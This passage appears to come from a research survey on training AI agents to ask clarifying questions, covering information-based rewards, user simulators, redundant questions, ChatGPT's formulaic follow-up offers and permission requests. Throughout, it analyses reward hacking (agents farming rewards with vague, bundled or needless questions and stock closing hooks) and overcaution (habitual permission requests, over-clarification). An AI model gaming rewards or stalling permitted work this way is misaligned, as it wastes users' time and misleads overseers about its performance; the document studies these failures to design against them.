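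The formula measures whether the reply affected the agent's next action, which can happen even if the reply didn't help. An agent could ask "Could you tell me more?" and repeat the answer back to the user. The formula would give this a high score, because the agent would be unlikely to produce those words without having read the reply.

To keep the reward tied to results, the method multiplies it by a fixed weight and by a *gate*:

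gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s* ÷ *T*)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the task results within a group of rollouts and *T* is a constant. If every rollout gets the same result, the gate is 0.5, its highest value. If one rollout in five succeeds, *s* is 0.4. The gate is then 0.31 with *T* at 0.5, the setting for two of the three benchmarks, and only 0.0003 with *T* at 0.05, the setting for the third, τ²-Bench. The agent therefore learns from information when the results are all alike, and more from the results when they differ.

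The paper checked whether the agent had learned to ask generic open questions instead of *targeted* ones, which ask for at least one item that the task needs, such as an order number. It looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, with and without the gate:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic open questions among the top 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
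| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic open question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Advantage of targeted questions at matched reply length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation between reply length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The information reward alone did not favour precise questions. Without the gate, generic questions were almost as common as targeted ones among the best-rewarded turns, and they earned slightly more on average. Conversations also grew by about three turns, and the average response was a third longer.

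A long reply can change the next action simply because it contains more text. To control for this, the paper paired targeted and generic questions that drew replies of similar length and averaged the difference in their rewards. With the gate, the targeted questions earned 0.319 more, so their advantage did not come from drawing longer replies. This is about twice the unmatched difference of 0.156, perhaps because longer replies had raised the rewards of generic questions or because the matched pairs were unusual. Without the gate, targeted questions had no advantage even when replies were similar in length.

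The shares in the top 10% depend on how often the agent asks each kind of question. An agent that asks more generic questions will have more of them in the top 10%, even if the reward treats both kinds alike. The average rewards and the matched comparison are less affected by this, and they support the same conclusion.

The gate also doesn't check the questions themselves. It is highest when every rollout fails, so a vague question can still earn credit in that case. Early in training on τ²-Bench, all rollouts in a group had the same result in 76% of groups for one model and 81% for the other. A designer who relies on the gate should therefore check the questions in those groups separately.

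A further comparison on τ²-Bench sorted the agent's actions by quality. Good actions earned an average information reward of 0.380, and meaningless ones, such as invalid or repeated tool calls, earned 0.017. This means the reply to a good action made each token of the next action about 1.5 times as likely, while the reply to a meaningless one hardly changed the likelihood. The reward is clearly not random, but the "good" category includes any message that is neither empty nor a repeat. A first "Could you tell me more?" would count as good, so the comparison gives little evidence about vague questions.

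Performance was stable with reward weights from 0.1 to 0.5 but fell significantly at 2.0, which the paper attributes to the agent putting replies ahead of the task. In the example where the gate is 0.31, the information advantage has about 15% as much influence as the task results at a weight of 0.5, and 62% as much at 2.0.

Removing the task results from training lowered the average benchmark score more than removing only the gate. For a 7B model, the score fell from 0.455 to 0.312 without the task results and to 0.400 without the gate. For a 4B model, it fell from 0.481 to 0.319 without the task results, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326, and to 0.425 without the gate.

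### Several questions in one turn

If the reward depends on whether a turn asks about a missing fact, an agent can improve its odds by asking about many things at once. "When do you need to arrive, do you have a bag to check, do you mind a connection, and is this a work trip?" might earn full credit for its first question alone. If each question has an independent 30% chance of asking about a missing fact, the chance that at least one does is 51% with two questions and 76% with four.

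In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this the "shotgun effect". They trained models on 1,600 logged conversations between pharmacists and patients, without a user simulator. At each point in a conversation, a language model listed the facts the pharmacist went on to collect. A question scored 1 if it asked directly about one of those facts, 0.5 if it was closely relevant and 0 otherwise.

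To discourage bundling, they added a format score of 1 for exactly one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for three or more. When the agent is right to continue the conversation, its total reward is

1 + β × question score + format score,

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. If it continues when it should have stopped, it earns nothing.

A second question lowers the format score by 0.5. If each question independently has a chance *h* of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the second raises the expected question score by *h*(1 − *h*), which is at most 0.25. The second question therefore lowers the expected total reward whenever β is below 2.

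The format score cannot fall below 0, however, so questions after the third add no further penalty. With β at 2, an agent whose questions each have a 10% chance of hitting would earn 2.2 on average for one question and about 2.6 for fifteen. With β at 1, it would earn 2.1 for one and about 1.8 for fifteen. A designer who uses this reward should keep β low or make the penalty grow with every extra question.

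Training raised a 7B model's average format score from 0.63 to 0.92. Some of this increase came from better decisions about when to stop. A wrong decision sets the format score to 0, and the share of correct decisions rose from 75% to 94%. Every reinforcement learning run included the format score, so the experiments do not show how much bundling the score prevented.

A strict limit of one question can rule out good bundled questions. For example, a traveller may prefer to give the date and time of a meeting in one reply. A model that learned by imitating the pharmacists scored only 0.57 for format, although 89% of its stopping decisions were correct, which suggests the pharmacists did not always ask exactly one question. The simulator can also discourage bundling by revealing at most one detail per question, as in HiL-Bench.

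Limiting the number of turns has the opposite effect, because it encourages the agent to get more from each one. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request for an image. It was allowed one question for each hidden detail and earned reward for the share of details it recovered. With patient simulated users, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without asking questions, the assistant recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from its questions rather than better guesses.

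But the questions also grew longer, by 22 to 37 words on average across the comparisons with a fixed number of questions. Some of the extra words may have made the questions more precise, and others may have added new ones. A designer who penalises each turn should therefore also count how many facts the agent asks for in each turn.

Wei and colleagues point out a related risk with specific questions that fit almost every case. Pharmacists often ask whether a patient is pregnant, for example, so a model could earn credit by asking this in any conversation. Wei and colleagues suggest leaving out facts that appear in more than, say, 80% of a sample of conversations. This removes the easy credit, but also the incentive to ask common questions that matter for safety. A model trained on the filtered data would learn to stop asking when pregnancy is the only fact left to establish. A separate rule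 needs to require such questions.

### An analogy from tool calls

Srinivasan's Stanford student project, *Learning When to Use Tools*, shows how far an agent can go to collect a small bonus. Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model, to solve simple tasks with a calculator and a fact lookup. One version of the reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for each call to a tool that suited the task, and subtracted 0.01 for each step.

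The agent made 8.1 calls per task, close to the limit of 10 steps, when about one was enough. It still answered 98% of tasks correctly, so the success rate did not reveal the problem. After a deduction of 0.1 per call, it scored 0.17, compared with 0.89 for an agent that had been penalised for each call during training.

This is only an analogy, because the agent was calling a program rather than a person. The agent could also earn the bonus again by repeating a call, which is more like repeating a question than asking a vague one. But the example shows that an agent can keep solving its tasks while it collects a bonus for behaviour that no longer helps.

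Not every bonus leads to this. *Not Every User Says It All* added 0.1 to the reward of an already trained agent for moves such as asking for missing information. Over 40 further training steps, the share of rollouts that earned the bonus did not rise, and performance on 100 held-out tasks did not improve. The bonus gave a signal different from the task reward in only 6.6% of groups. Although 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the user's opening message, the bonus was too weak to change behaviour in this short run. A longer run or a larger bonus might have had more effect.

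### What the simulator should refuse to answer

A simulator can prevent much of this by answering only what the agent asks. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulator's prompt includes the user's intended meaning and requires a one-sentence answer, or "That is irrelevant" if the background information does not contain the answer.

This blocks questions about unrelated matters but may not block vague ones. "What exactly did you mean?" has an answer in the background information, and a one-sentence reply may reveal all of it. The strict τ-Bench prompt is safer here because it also requires the question to be specific.

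The simulator should not be given anything that the agent is supposed to work out. If it is told which ticket is correct, the agent can ask "Which flight should I book?" and earn full reward by copying the answer. Such a question could also earn a high information reward under a method like InfoPO, because the reply largely determines the agent's next action. Zhang, Knox and Choi removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies may still give strong clues.

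*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives its simulated user only the details that a person would have to supply, such as the time of a family dinner. The 199 multi-turn validation tasks contain 268 such details. The simulated user declines questions about anything else, so the agent cannot get from the user what it should retrieve from the services. Because the design prevents this shortcut, the benchmark doesn't show how often agents would take it.

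A simulated user can reply incorrectly even when its prompt is well designed. *MultiVerse* cites an analysis that found simulator errors in 40–47% of conversations with the τ-Bench simulator, and in 16% in a newer setting that restricted what the simulated user could do. Weaker models can also fail to follow the user's intent. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a 3B simulator's replies matched that intent in only one of eight audited cases, while a 7B simulator's replies matched it in all eight. An agent may lose reward for a good question because the simulator answered it badly.

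The choice of user simulator can affect an agent's score more than the training method does. When *InfoPO* tested the same trained agent with a stronger model simulating the user, the agent's score on τ²-Bench rose from 0.173 to 0.215. The paper's training method beat the best competing method on that benchmark by only about 0.01.

Before training, a designer can test whether a simulator rewards vague questions by running a script that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" at every turn and counting the hidden facts it collects. If the script gets most of them, an agent can learn to do the same. A second script that asks ten unrelated questions per turn would test for bundling. The designer should also try good questions worded in different ways, because a simulator that rejects too many of them could teach the agent not to ask.

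### What success with a simulator cannot show about people

A high success rate with a cooperative simulator shows that the agent can use information once it has it, but not that people would volunteer the same information or know which details the agent lacks. The simulator has the full goal written down and can check what is missing from the conversation, while people often leave out a detail because it seems obvious to them.

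Pranav M R and colleagues tested how well training with simulated users carried over to people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants described a picture and then answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wished, up to 15. The final description moved about twice as far towards a detailed reference description with the trained assistant as with the untrained one, so the training carried over, at least for this task. The simulated users were told never to volunteer details, so the test does not cover agents trained with talkative ones.

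When the assistant could decide how many questions to ask simulated users, the trained version asked more than the untrained one. With real participants, who decided when to stop, the trained version asked fewer, at 2.8 per round compared with 4.9. Its questions were about 21 words longer and the replies about 17 words longer, but the rounds were still shorter, at 440 seconds on average compared with 534. Counting questions alone would therefore have exaggerated how much effort the participants saved.

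The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could stop answering at any point, but this did not solve the problem. When they tested both versions with impatient simulated users, the new one recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. The simulated users' patience did not depend on how useful the questions were, whereas the researchers suggest that real people may stop once they feel they have said what matters.

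Participants could also look at the picture throughout, so they could usually answer questions about it. But a traveller who has not decided whether to stay for dinner after a meeting cannot look up the latest flight home they would accept. The agent may need to offer such users options or explain the consequences of a choice, which it cannot practise with a simulator that has a fixed goal.

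## Questions about information the agent already has

Even a precise question wastes the user's time if it is redundant. In the Boston-to-Chicago booking, a redundant question can arise in four ways:

- The fact is in the request. The user wrote that they want to fly on Thursday, and the agent asks which day they are travelling.
- The user mentioned the fact later. They referred to a noon meeting two messages ago, and the agent asks when they need to arrive.
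- A tool would return the fact. The agent asks for a reservation number that it could find by searching under the user's name.
- The agent has already asked. The user said they had no preferred airline, and the agent asks again.

Asking the user for something a tool could return can also produce a wrong answer. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser for simulated users. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the site held data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. When the agent received the original instruction instead, it asked nothing and succeeded.

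### Why training may reward redundant questions

A judge that sees the question "Which city are you leaving from?" without the conversation would rate it highly even if the user has already named the city, because the question is clear, specific and relevant to booking a flight. A judge with more information can make the same mistake if it checks only whether the user can answer.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) describe how training can reward redundant questions. They trained a model to ask about software bug reports from which they had removed some details. Part of its reward depended on whether the full report contained the answers to its questions. A redundant question always passes that check, because its answer is in both versions. If the shortened report says that the build failed with exit code 1, asking "What exit code does the build return?"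 earns credit but provides no new information.

The simulator can also hide the problem by answering anyway. If it replies "Boston" a second time, the conversation continues as though the question had been useful. Some simulators invent an answer. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task. When the researchers required an agent to ask at least one question before acting, it succeeded on 17 of 36 complete action requests, down from 21. In the five tasks it newly failed, the simulated user had answered with a constraint that was not in the instruction, and the agent followed it.

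Rewards for information solve only part of this problem. A reply that repeats a known fact changes little, so it earns almost nothing, as with the repeated actions in *InfoPO*. But if the user supplies a fact that the agent could have looked up, the reward is as large as for a fact that only the user knows, because neither was already in the agent's context.

An agent may also lose less reward by asking than by searching. Suppose each step deducts 0.02, a lookup takes four steps and a question takes one. The agent then loses less by asking as long as the additional penalty for a question is below 0.06. If the lookup finds the right fact only 90% of the time, the simulator always supplies it, and the agent needs it to earn a task reward of 1, that limit rises to 0.16.

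### Reward or poor use of the context?

An agent may ask for a known fact simply because it failed to find it in a long context. To check, a designer can stop the agent just before it asks and request the fact directly, using the same context. An agent that replies "Boston" can find the fact, so the reward becomes a more likely explanation. The direct request may also prompt the agent to look harder, so it helps to test each cause by changing something else:

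| Possible cause | Change that should reduce redundant questions |
|---|---|
| The judge lacks the context | Show the judge the whole conversation and retrain |
| The simulator answers anyway | Make it reply "I've already told you" and retrain |
| Searching costs more than asking | Remove the penalty for lookup steps and retrain |
| The agent uses long contexts poorly | Move the fact into the latest message, without retraining |

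The designer should also measure redundant questions before reinforcement learning begins. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that after their model had learned from examples, but before any reward for questions applied, it often asked about details already in the report. Inputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, or about two pages, so a long context did not cause these questions either. The model had probably learned what clarifying questions look like before it learned to check whether it needed to ask them.

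### LHAW's long tasks with missing details

*LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), by Pu, Lee and colleagues, measured needless questions on long tasks. Scale AI published it in February 2026. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks covering office work, code repair and the use of online tools. Pu and colleagues kept tasks on which models did reasonably well with full instructions, then removed details in three stages.

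First, a language model divided each instruction into small pieces of information, such as a file name or a deadline. It rated each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would ruin the task) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover the value). The priority for removal was

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

A required output file name that the agent cannot guess scores 1, but an equally critical input file that it might find by listing a folder scores 0.5.

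Next, the model deleted one or two pieces and tidied the wording. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file". Of 233 candidate tasks, the test agent failed every attempt on 173 when details were vague, compared with 146 when they were deleted. They suggest that an agent notices a gap more easily than a vague phrase.

Finally, agents attempted each altered task several times. A task was *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if results varied and *benign* if every attempt succeeded. This stage also removed alterations that created a different but valid task. Deleting the age range from "find all users between 18 and 34", for example, leaves a request that an agent can complete as written. The final set has 285 tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

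A simulated user could supply the deleted details, and a judge model then checked each attempt that contained a question. Three of its flags make up a category called over-clarification:

- *Redundant questions* repeat an earlier question or ask for information the user has already provided.
- *Unnecessary questions* ask for something stated in the task.
- *Excessive cost* applies when the agent asks at least three questions and gains little from them.

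A separate flag covers deleted information that the agent could have discovered by exploring. LHAW counts this as poor targeting, so the over-clarification rates below mostly leave out questions that a tool could have answered:

| Model | Attempts with questions | Over-clarification | Failed attempts with questions | Over-clarification in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 32 | 16% |
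| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 40 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 50 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 53 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 134 | 46% |

These figures are shares of attempts, not of questions, and they combine all three flags. The higher rates in failed attempts do not show that needless questions caused the failures. Harder tasks may lead to both needless questions and failure. The excessive-cost flag also depends on how much performance improved, so a failed attempt is more likely to receive it.

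GPT-5.2 asked questions more often than Claude Opus 4.5 on the online-tool tasks, but the extra questions brought little benefit. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 73%, while access to the user raised their success rates by 32 and 31 percentage points respectively. Every task had something missing, and the instructions warned agents of this, so the rates could be quite different on ordinary requests. Newer models may also behave differently.

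### Which missing details matter

An agent that no longer asks redundant questions must still choose which missing facts to ask about. Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied this choice using 500 real software issues. They sorted the information in each issue into six categories, then had a language model write three versions with different categories missing. A coding agent succeeded on 23.7% of a sample of 700 versions, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

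To estimate how much each category mattered, they trained statistical models to predict success from the categories present. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Error information, such as an error message or a description of the faulty output, had the highest average value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098) and the expected behaviour (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

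The paper argues that people most often leave out information that matters less, but this is hard to assess because its figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of unclear issues and error information from 33%, but the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most important category and the one most often missing.

The second part of the study examined which questions users can answer, again using the full issue as a stand-in for the user's knowledge. Answerable questions tended to be requests for something the user could see, copy or run, such as "Share the stack trace", rather than questions about the program's internal workings, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

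Vijayvargiya and colleagues used both findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks all its questions before a coding agent starts work. These are the results on 250 issues:

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after learning from examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after full training | 36.8% | 3.0 |
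| None needed (full issue) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its main gain is that it needed 41% fewer questions. The reason the training worked is less clear. Without the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, which the paper attributes to the harm done by unanswerable questions. But the version trained only on examples solved far fewer tasks than the final model, even though its answerability score was slightly higher (0.382 against 0.373). The paper also doesn't report a run without the penalty for redundant questions, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

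### Testing whether the agent had the answer

Their check for redundancy is useful well beyond software. One pass of a judge model tries to answer each question from the shortened issue or says "I don't know". A second pass decides whether the answers it found make the questions redundant. A designer can extend this into a test for any agent:

1. Save everything the agent could see just before it asked, including the conversation, the user's profile and earlier tool results. Leave out the user's reply and the agent's own reasoning, which may contain guesses.
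2. Split bundled questions so that each asks for one fact.
3. Give a separate model the saved context and the question. Tell it to answer and quote the passage that supports the answer, or to say that the context does not contain one.
4. Use a program to confirm that the quoted passage exists.
5. Compare the answer with the user's true goal, which the simulator has during training. For real conversations, use the user's reply.
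6. If the answer is correct and the passage supports it, count the question as redundant. The location of the passage shows whether the fact came from the request, a later message or a tool result.
7. For the remaining questions, let the model use the agent's read-only tools on a copy of the system as it was at that moment. A correct answer here means the agent could have looked the fact up.
8. Check separately for repeated questions, including those the user could not answer the first time.

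Suppose a designer runs the first six steps on 100 questions. The model offers answers to 41. In four cases the quoted passage doesn't exist, and in three the answer is wrong, which leaves 34 flagged as redundant. People then read all 100 and find these errors:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Not redundant | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

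The test finds 90% of the redundant questions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Some of these errors come from lucky guesses, which are especially likely on yes-or-no questions. For example, the model might quote a calendar entry that says "lunch with Dana" and correctly guess that the user must arrive by noon, although the entry gives no place or time.

With these error rates, the designer can correct later measurements without reading every question:

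true rate = (flagged rate − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10).

If the test flags 34% of questions as redundant, the true rate is 30%. The test's errors matter more once redundant questions become rare. If only 5 in 100 questions are redundant, the test will flag about 14, and roughly two-thirds of those flags will be mistakes. A penalty based on the test would then apply mostly to questions that were not redundant.

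The judge may also be inconsistent. In one example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, it labelled GPT-5 Nano's request for a minimal snippet reproducing the bug as redundant, but CLARITI's request for a reproducible example as answerable. The published questions are abridged, so the full wording may explain the difference. Running the test twice on a sample would help show how often the labels change.

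### When confirming a known fact is justified

An answer in the context may be out of date, contradict something else or be too important to leave unchecked. If a profile lists a card that expired in June, the agent can reasonably ask whether the user has a new one. The three wrong answers in the example above deserve a closer look because the context may have contained an old fact that the reply to the question corrected.

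*TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in online medical consultations, counts a question as repeated only if the user answered it clearly in an earlier turn and has reported nothing since that could change the answer. A doctor who asks about fever again after the patient's symptoms worsen is not repeating the question. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which evaluates voice agents, also allows an agent to read back codes, dates and amounts, since speech recognition may have transcribed them wrongly.

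The break-even calculation helps with facts where a mistake has serious consequences. Suppose a stored fact has a 2% chance of being wrong, and confirming it would remove that risk. If a correct booking earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, confirmation is worth 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so even a small penalty for asking outweighs it. If a wrong booking loses 9 instead, confirmation is worth 10 × 0.02 = 0.20.

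Penalising every question about a known fact would teach agents to ignore requests for a final check. In *PersonaCUABench*, 53% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had already stated, while only 24% concerned one the user had left out. Not all of the 53% were redundant, because some users ask for confirmation. On tasks such as sending an offer, when the user wanted to review the work first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user told them to act.

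When an agent has good reason to confirm information it already has, it should normally state that information and why it doubts it. For example, it could ask, "Your profile lists a card that expired in June. Do you have a new one?" Unlike "Which card should I use?", this lets the user correct the record quickly and lets a judge check the agent's reason for asking.

### Comparing repairs

The simplest fix is to tell the agent not to ask for anything its tools can retrieve, as the prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does. But an agent may wrongly believe that it can find the answer itself. Trinh and colleagues initially let coding agents skip a question if they could resolve it from the code. When they replaced this with a rule against inferring answers from the code, Claude Code's pass rate rose by 22% in relative terms. The gain was less than three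 percentage points, but it shows that the permission had suppressed some useful questions.

General warnings about the user's time have a similar drawback. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions instead of 186, and having access to the user raised its average progress score by 16.7 points instead of 23.3.

Penalising only questions that fail the context test is more precise. With a penalty of 0.5 and the error rates above, a redundant question loses 0.45 on average and any other question loses 0.05. Research on tool use supports this targeting by analogy. *R²* (2026) trained a model that calls tools to inspect images, and found that an extra penalty on every call led to lower accuracy and more calls than a penalty limited to problems that needed no tool.

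Vijayvargiya and colleagues reject a set of questions if more than half are redundant. In a set that passes, a redundant question loses credit for being redundant but gains the same amount for being answerable, so it earns as much as a new question the user cannot answer. Giving answerability credit only when the fact is missing from the shortened issue would stop redundant questions from earning it.

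Another repair is to decide where to look before asking anything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 events from customer-service tasks by the source of the missing information. In 89.1% of them, the source was the system, its tools or its policies, not the user. Their method generates several interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. It then calculates two quantities:

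disagreement = entropy of the averaged predictions − average entropy of the separate predictions

remaining uncertainty = average entropy of the separate predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out the predictions are. Suppose one interpretation of the flight request clearly favors the morning flight and another the cheap one. Using natural logarithms, the disagreement is 0.69 and the remaining uncertainty is 0, so the agent asks the user. If both interpretations leave the agent evenly split between the same two reservations, the values swap and the agent checks its tools.

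With this method, a small model completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 25.2% when it could only ask the user and 22.9% when it could only check the tools. It asked slightly more questions than the ask-only version (2.20 per task against 2.03), so its advantage on this benchmark came from better use of tools rather than fewer questions. On a second benchmark, it asked 1.60 questions per task instead of 2.75 and completed 29.0% of tasks instead of 24.8%. Saving the user's time this way takes extra computation, because the method generates five interpretations each time it decides where to look.

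## Formulaic follow-up offers and permission requests

Formulaic questions often have nothing to do with what the user needs, even when they are clear, new and easy to answer, because the agent would ask them in any situation. A follow-up offer, such as "Would you like me to find a hotel?", comes after the work, and the user can ignore it in a few seconds. A permission request, such as "Shall I go ahead?", stops the work until the user replies.

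### How ChatGPT's endings changed

Follow-up offers are most familiar from ChatGPT. *Continuation prompt strategy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complains that the models add lines such as "Would you like me to also…" to almost every reply, and says this began in early 2025. OpenAI's documents do not give a starting date, but they record several related changes.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April 2025 describe an update that made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Four days later, OpenAI reverted its latest update to the model because the replies were too agreeable. Neither entry mentions closing offers, so they don't show that the update introduced them or that the reversal removed them.

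In August 2025, a supposed copy of GPT-5's system prompt circulated online. A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before a conversation starts. Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) reports that the text banned "Would you like me to", "should I", "if you want, I can" and similar phrases. Some readers suspected the text was a decoy, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's actual instructions.

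OpenAI's published policy was more favourable to follow-ups. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, encourages follow-ups in live chat but not when a program will read the output (OpenAI, 2025). For example, the model may ask whether the user's problem is solved or whether they would like more detail. OpenAI therefore intended its models to end at least some chat replies with an offer.

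Unlike an ordinary offer, a *teaser* hints at something useful but withholds it. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes complaints posted on Reddit on 7 March 2026. One ChatGPT reply about a haircut ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without naming it. On 16 March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" and gave "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" as examples. It published no figures for how common teasers were before or after the change.

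MediaCat links the teasers to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, but OpenAI's fix was for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI had updated that model on 3 March, partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" in conversation. A model trained to avoid dead ends could plausibly end more replies with an invitation to continue, though OpenAI may have meant something else by the phrase.

### Engagement or accident?

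Many commentators think these endings are meant to keep people talking. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an Atlantic article by Lila Shroff, who received a series of headache remedies from ChatGPT, each supposedly quicker than the last. Newser points out that longer conversations give AI companies more training data and more loyal users. MediaCat adds that heavier use would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers.

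These are reasons OpenAI might want longer conversations, but they are not evidence that it trained its models to prolong them. According to Newser, OpenAI says its goal is to be helpful. Its Model Spec also forbids its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. But that rule describes intended behaviour and doesn't show what the training rewarded. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

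MediaCat also suggests that the teasers could be accidental. If testers replied more often to answers that ended with a hook, training might have reinforced hooks. OpenAI's release notes from August 2024 make this more plausible. OpenAI had introduced an update that users tended to prefer, but it could not describe exactly how the replies differed. A stock ending could become common in the same way.

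Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model by how many messages users send. One version gives three tips in a single reply, so the user sends one message. The other gives one tip at a time and teases the next. If 60% of the users who see each teaser accept it, users send an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 messages. The second version nearly doubles the message count, but only 36% of its users receive all three tips.

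Reward models could also favour stock endings, because they may reward surface features, such as length, that happened to accompany the replies people preferred. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) describes a typical course of training in which replies improve at first and later become redundant or overcautious. Closing offers are a likely way for a model to exploit such rewards, because it can add one to any reply without improving the answer.

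Miao and colleagues also propose a way to detect such exploitation during training. Their reward model compresses each reply into a representation that keeps mainly the information that predicts human preference. They measure how far this representation lies from those of replies produced before reinforcement learning. In tests with four models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward model were outliers. A designer could read the endings of flagged replies to see whether a formula is spreading. The method would probably miss a formula that was already common before reinforcement learning, since replies containing it would not be outliers.

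Little direct evidence shows that raters prefer closing offers. In the experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, follow-up questions became slightly less common after preference training, which suggests the opposite, but those questions were not necessarily offers to do more work. Models can also make offers without being rewarded for them. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model kept offering to add items to the user's cart even though each question lowered its reward.

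A designer can test a particular reward model directly by scoring a few hundred finished replies in three forms:

- with no closing line
- with "Would you like me to…?" and a relevant offer
- with a neutral closing sentence of the same length.

If adding an offer raises the score and adding a neutral sentence does not, the reward model is biased towards offers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which magnifies even a tiny bias when the replies are otherwise equally good.

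### Who is asking for permission?

Some of an agent's permission requests come from the model and others from the software around it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in the original default mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, the software asked the user for approval before the agent ran a command or changed a file. It did this by rule, whether or not the model was uncertain. The model can also choose to stop and ask a question such as "Should I delete the old branch as well?"

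Rewarding or penalising questions directly affects only those the model chooses to write. It can reduce the software's permission prompts only by making the agent attempt fewer actions that trigger them. Designers should therefore log the two kinds of request separately, because otherwise a change in the software's rules could look like a change in the agent's judgement.

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a figure of 97% and announced that an automatic check would replace most of the prompts. These prompts come from the software, so the approval rates don't show that Claude itself asks too often.

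Less is known about the questions Claude chooses to ask. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an analysis in which Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. That comparison does not show how many pauses were necessary.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a user who reads every command will still approve 97% of them if 97% are acceptable. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when they have a real choice.

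A user's reply to a plan is also about five times as informative, on average, as a reply to a prompt. The entropy of the answer is 0.96 bits for a plan that users reject 39% of the time and 0.19 bits for a prompt that they refuse 3% of the time. The reply to a plan also arrives before the agent has done the work. But a rare refusal can still be very valuable if it prevents a serious mistake, so the designer also needs to consider how serious each mistake would be.

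### When a permission request is worth making

Suppose users refuse 3% of requests, each refusal prevents an error, and each request has a cost of 0.1. The benefit of asking is then

net benefit = refusal rate × cost of an error − question cost.

In the flight example, the result depends on whether the user can cancel the ticket:

| Action | Cost of an error | Expected saving | Net benefit of asking |
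|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Buy a ticket with free cancellation | 1 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

The agent should ask before buying the non-refundable ticket, but not before buying the one it can cancel. Asking is worthwhile only when the error cost is above about 3.3. Free cancellation brings the cost below that level, although it doesn't make a mistake less likely.

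The refusal rate should come from the same kind of action the agent is asking about. An overall rate of 3% might combine 1% for cancellable tickets with 8% for non-refundable ones. Using the average would then understate the value of asking before buying the non-refundable ones.

A reward can encourage habitual permission requests when the agent cannot tell which actions are risky. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for a harmful action that the user did not approve and 0.05 points for each request, and the simulated user stops every harmful action the agent asks about. Asking raises the agent's expected score if the action has more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If 1% of all actions are harmful and all actions look alike to the agent, it gets the highest expected score by asking before every action.

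Raising the penalty for each request to 0.2 would not fix this. The break-even chance would rise to 2%, and the same agent would earn the most reward by never asking, even before the harmful actions. The agent needs training examples that teach it to tell risky actions from safe ones, and no penalty can replace them.

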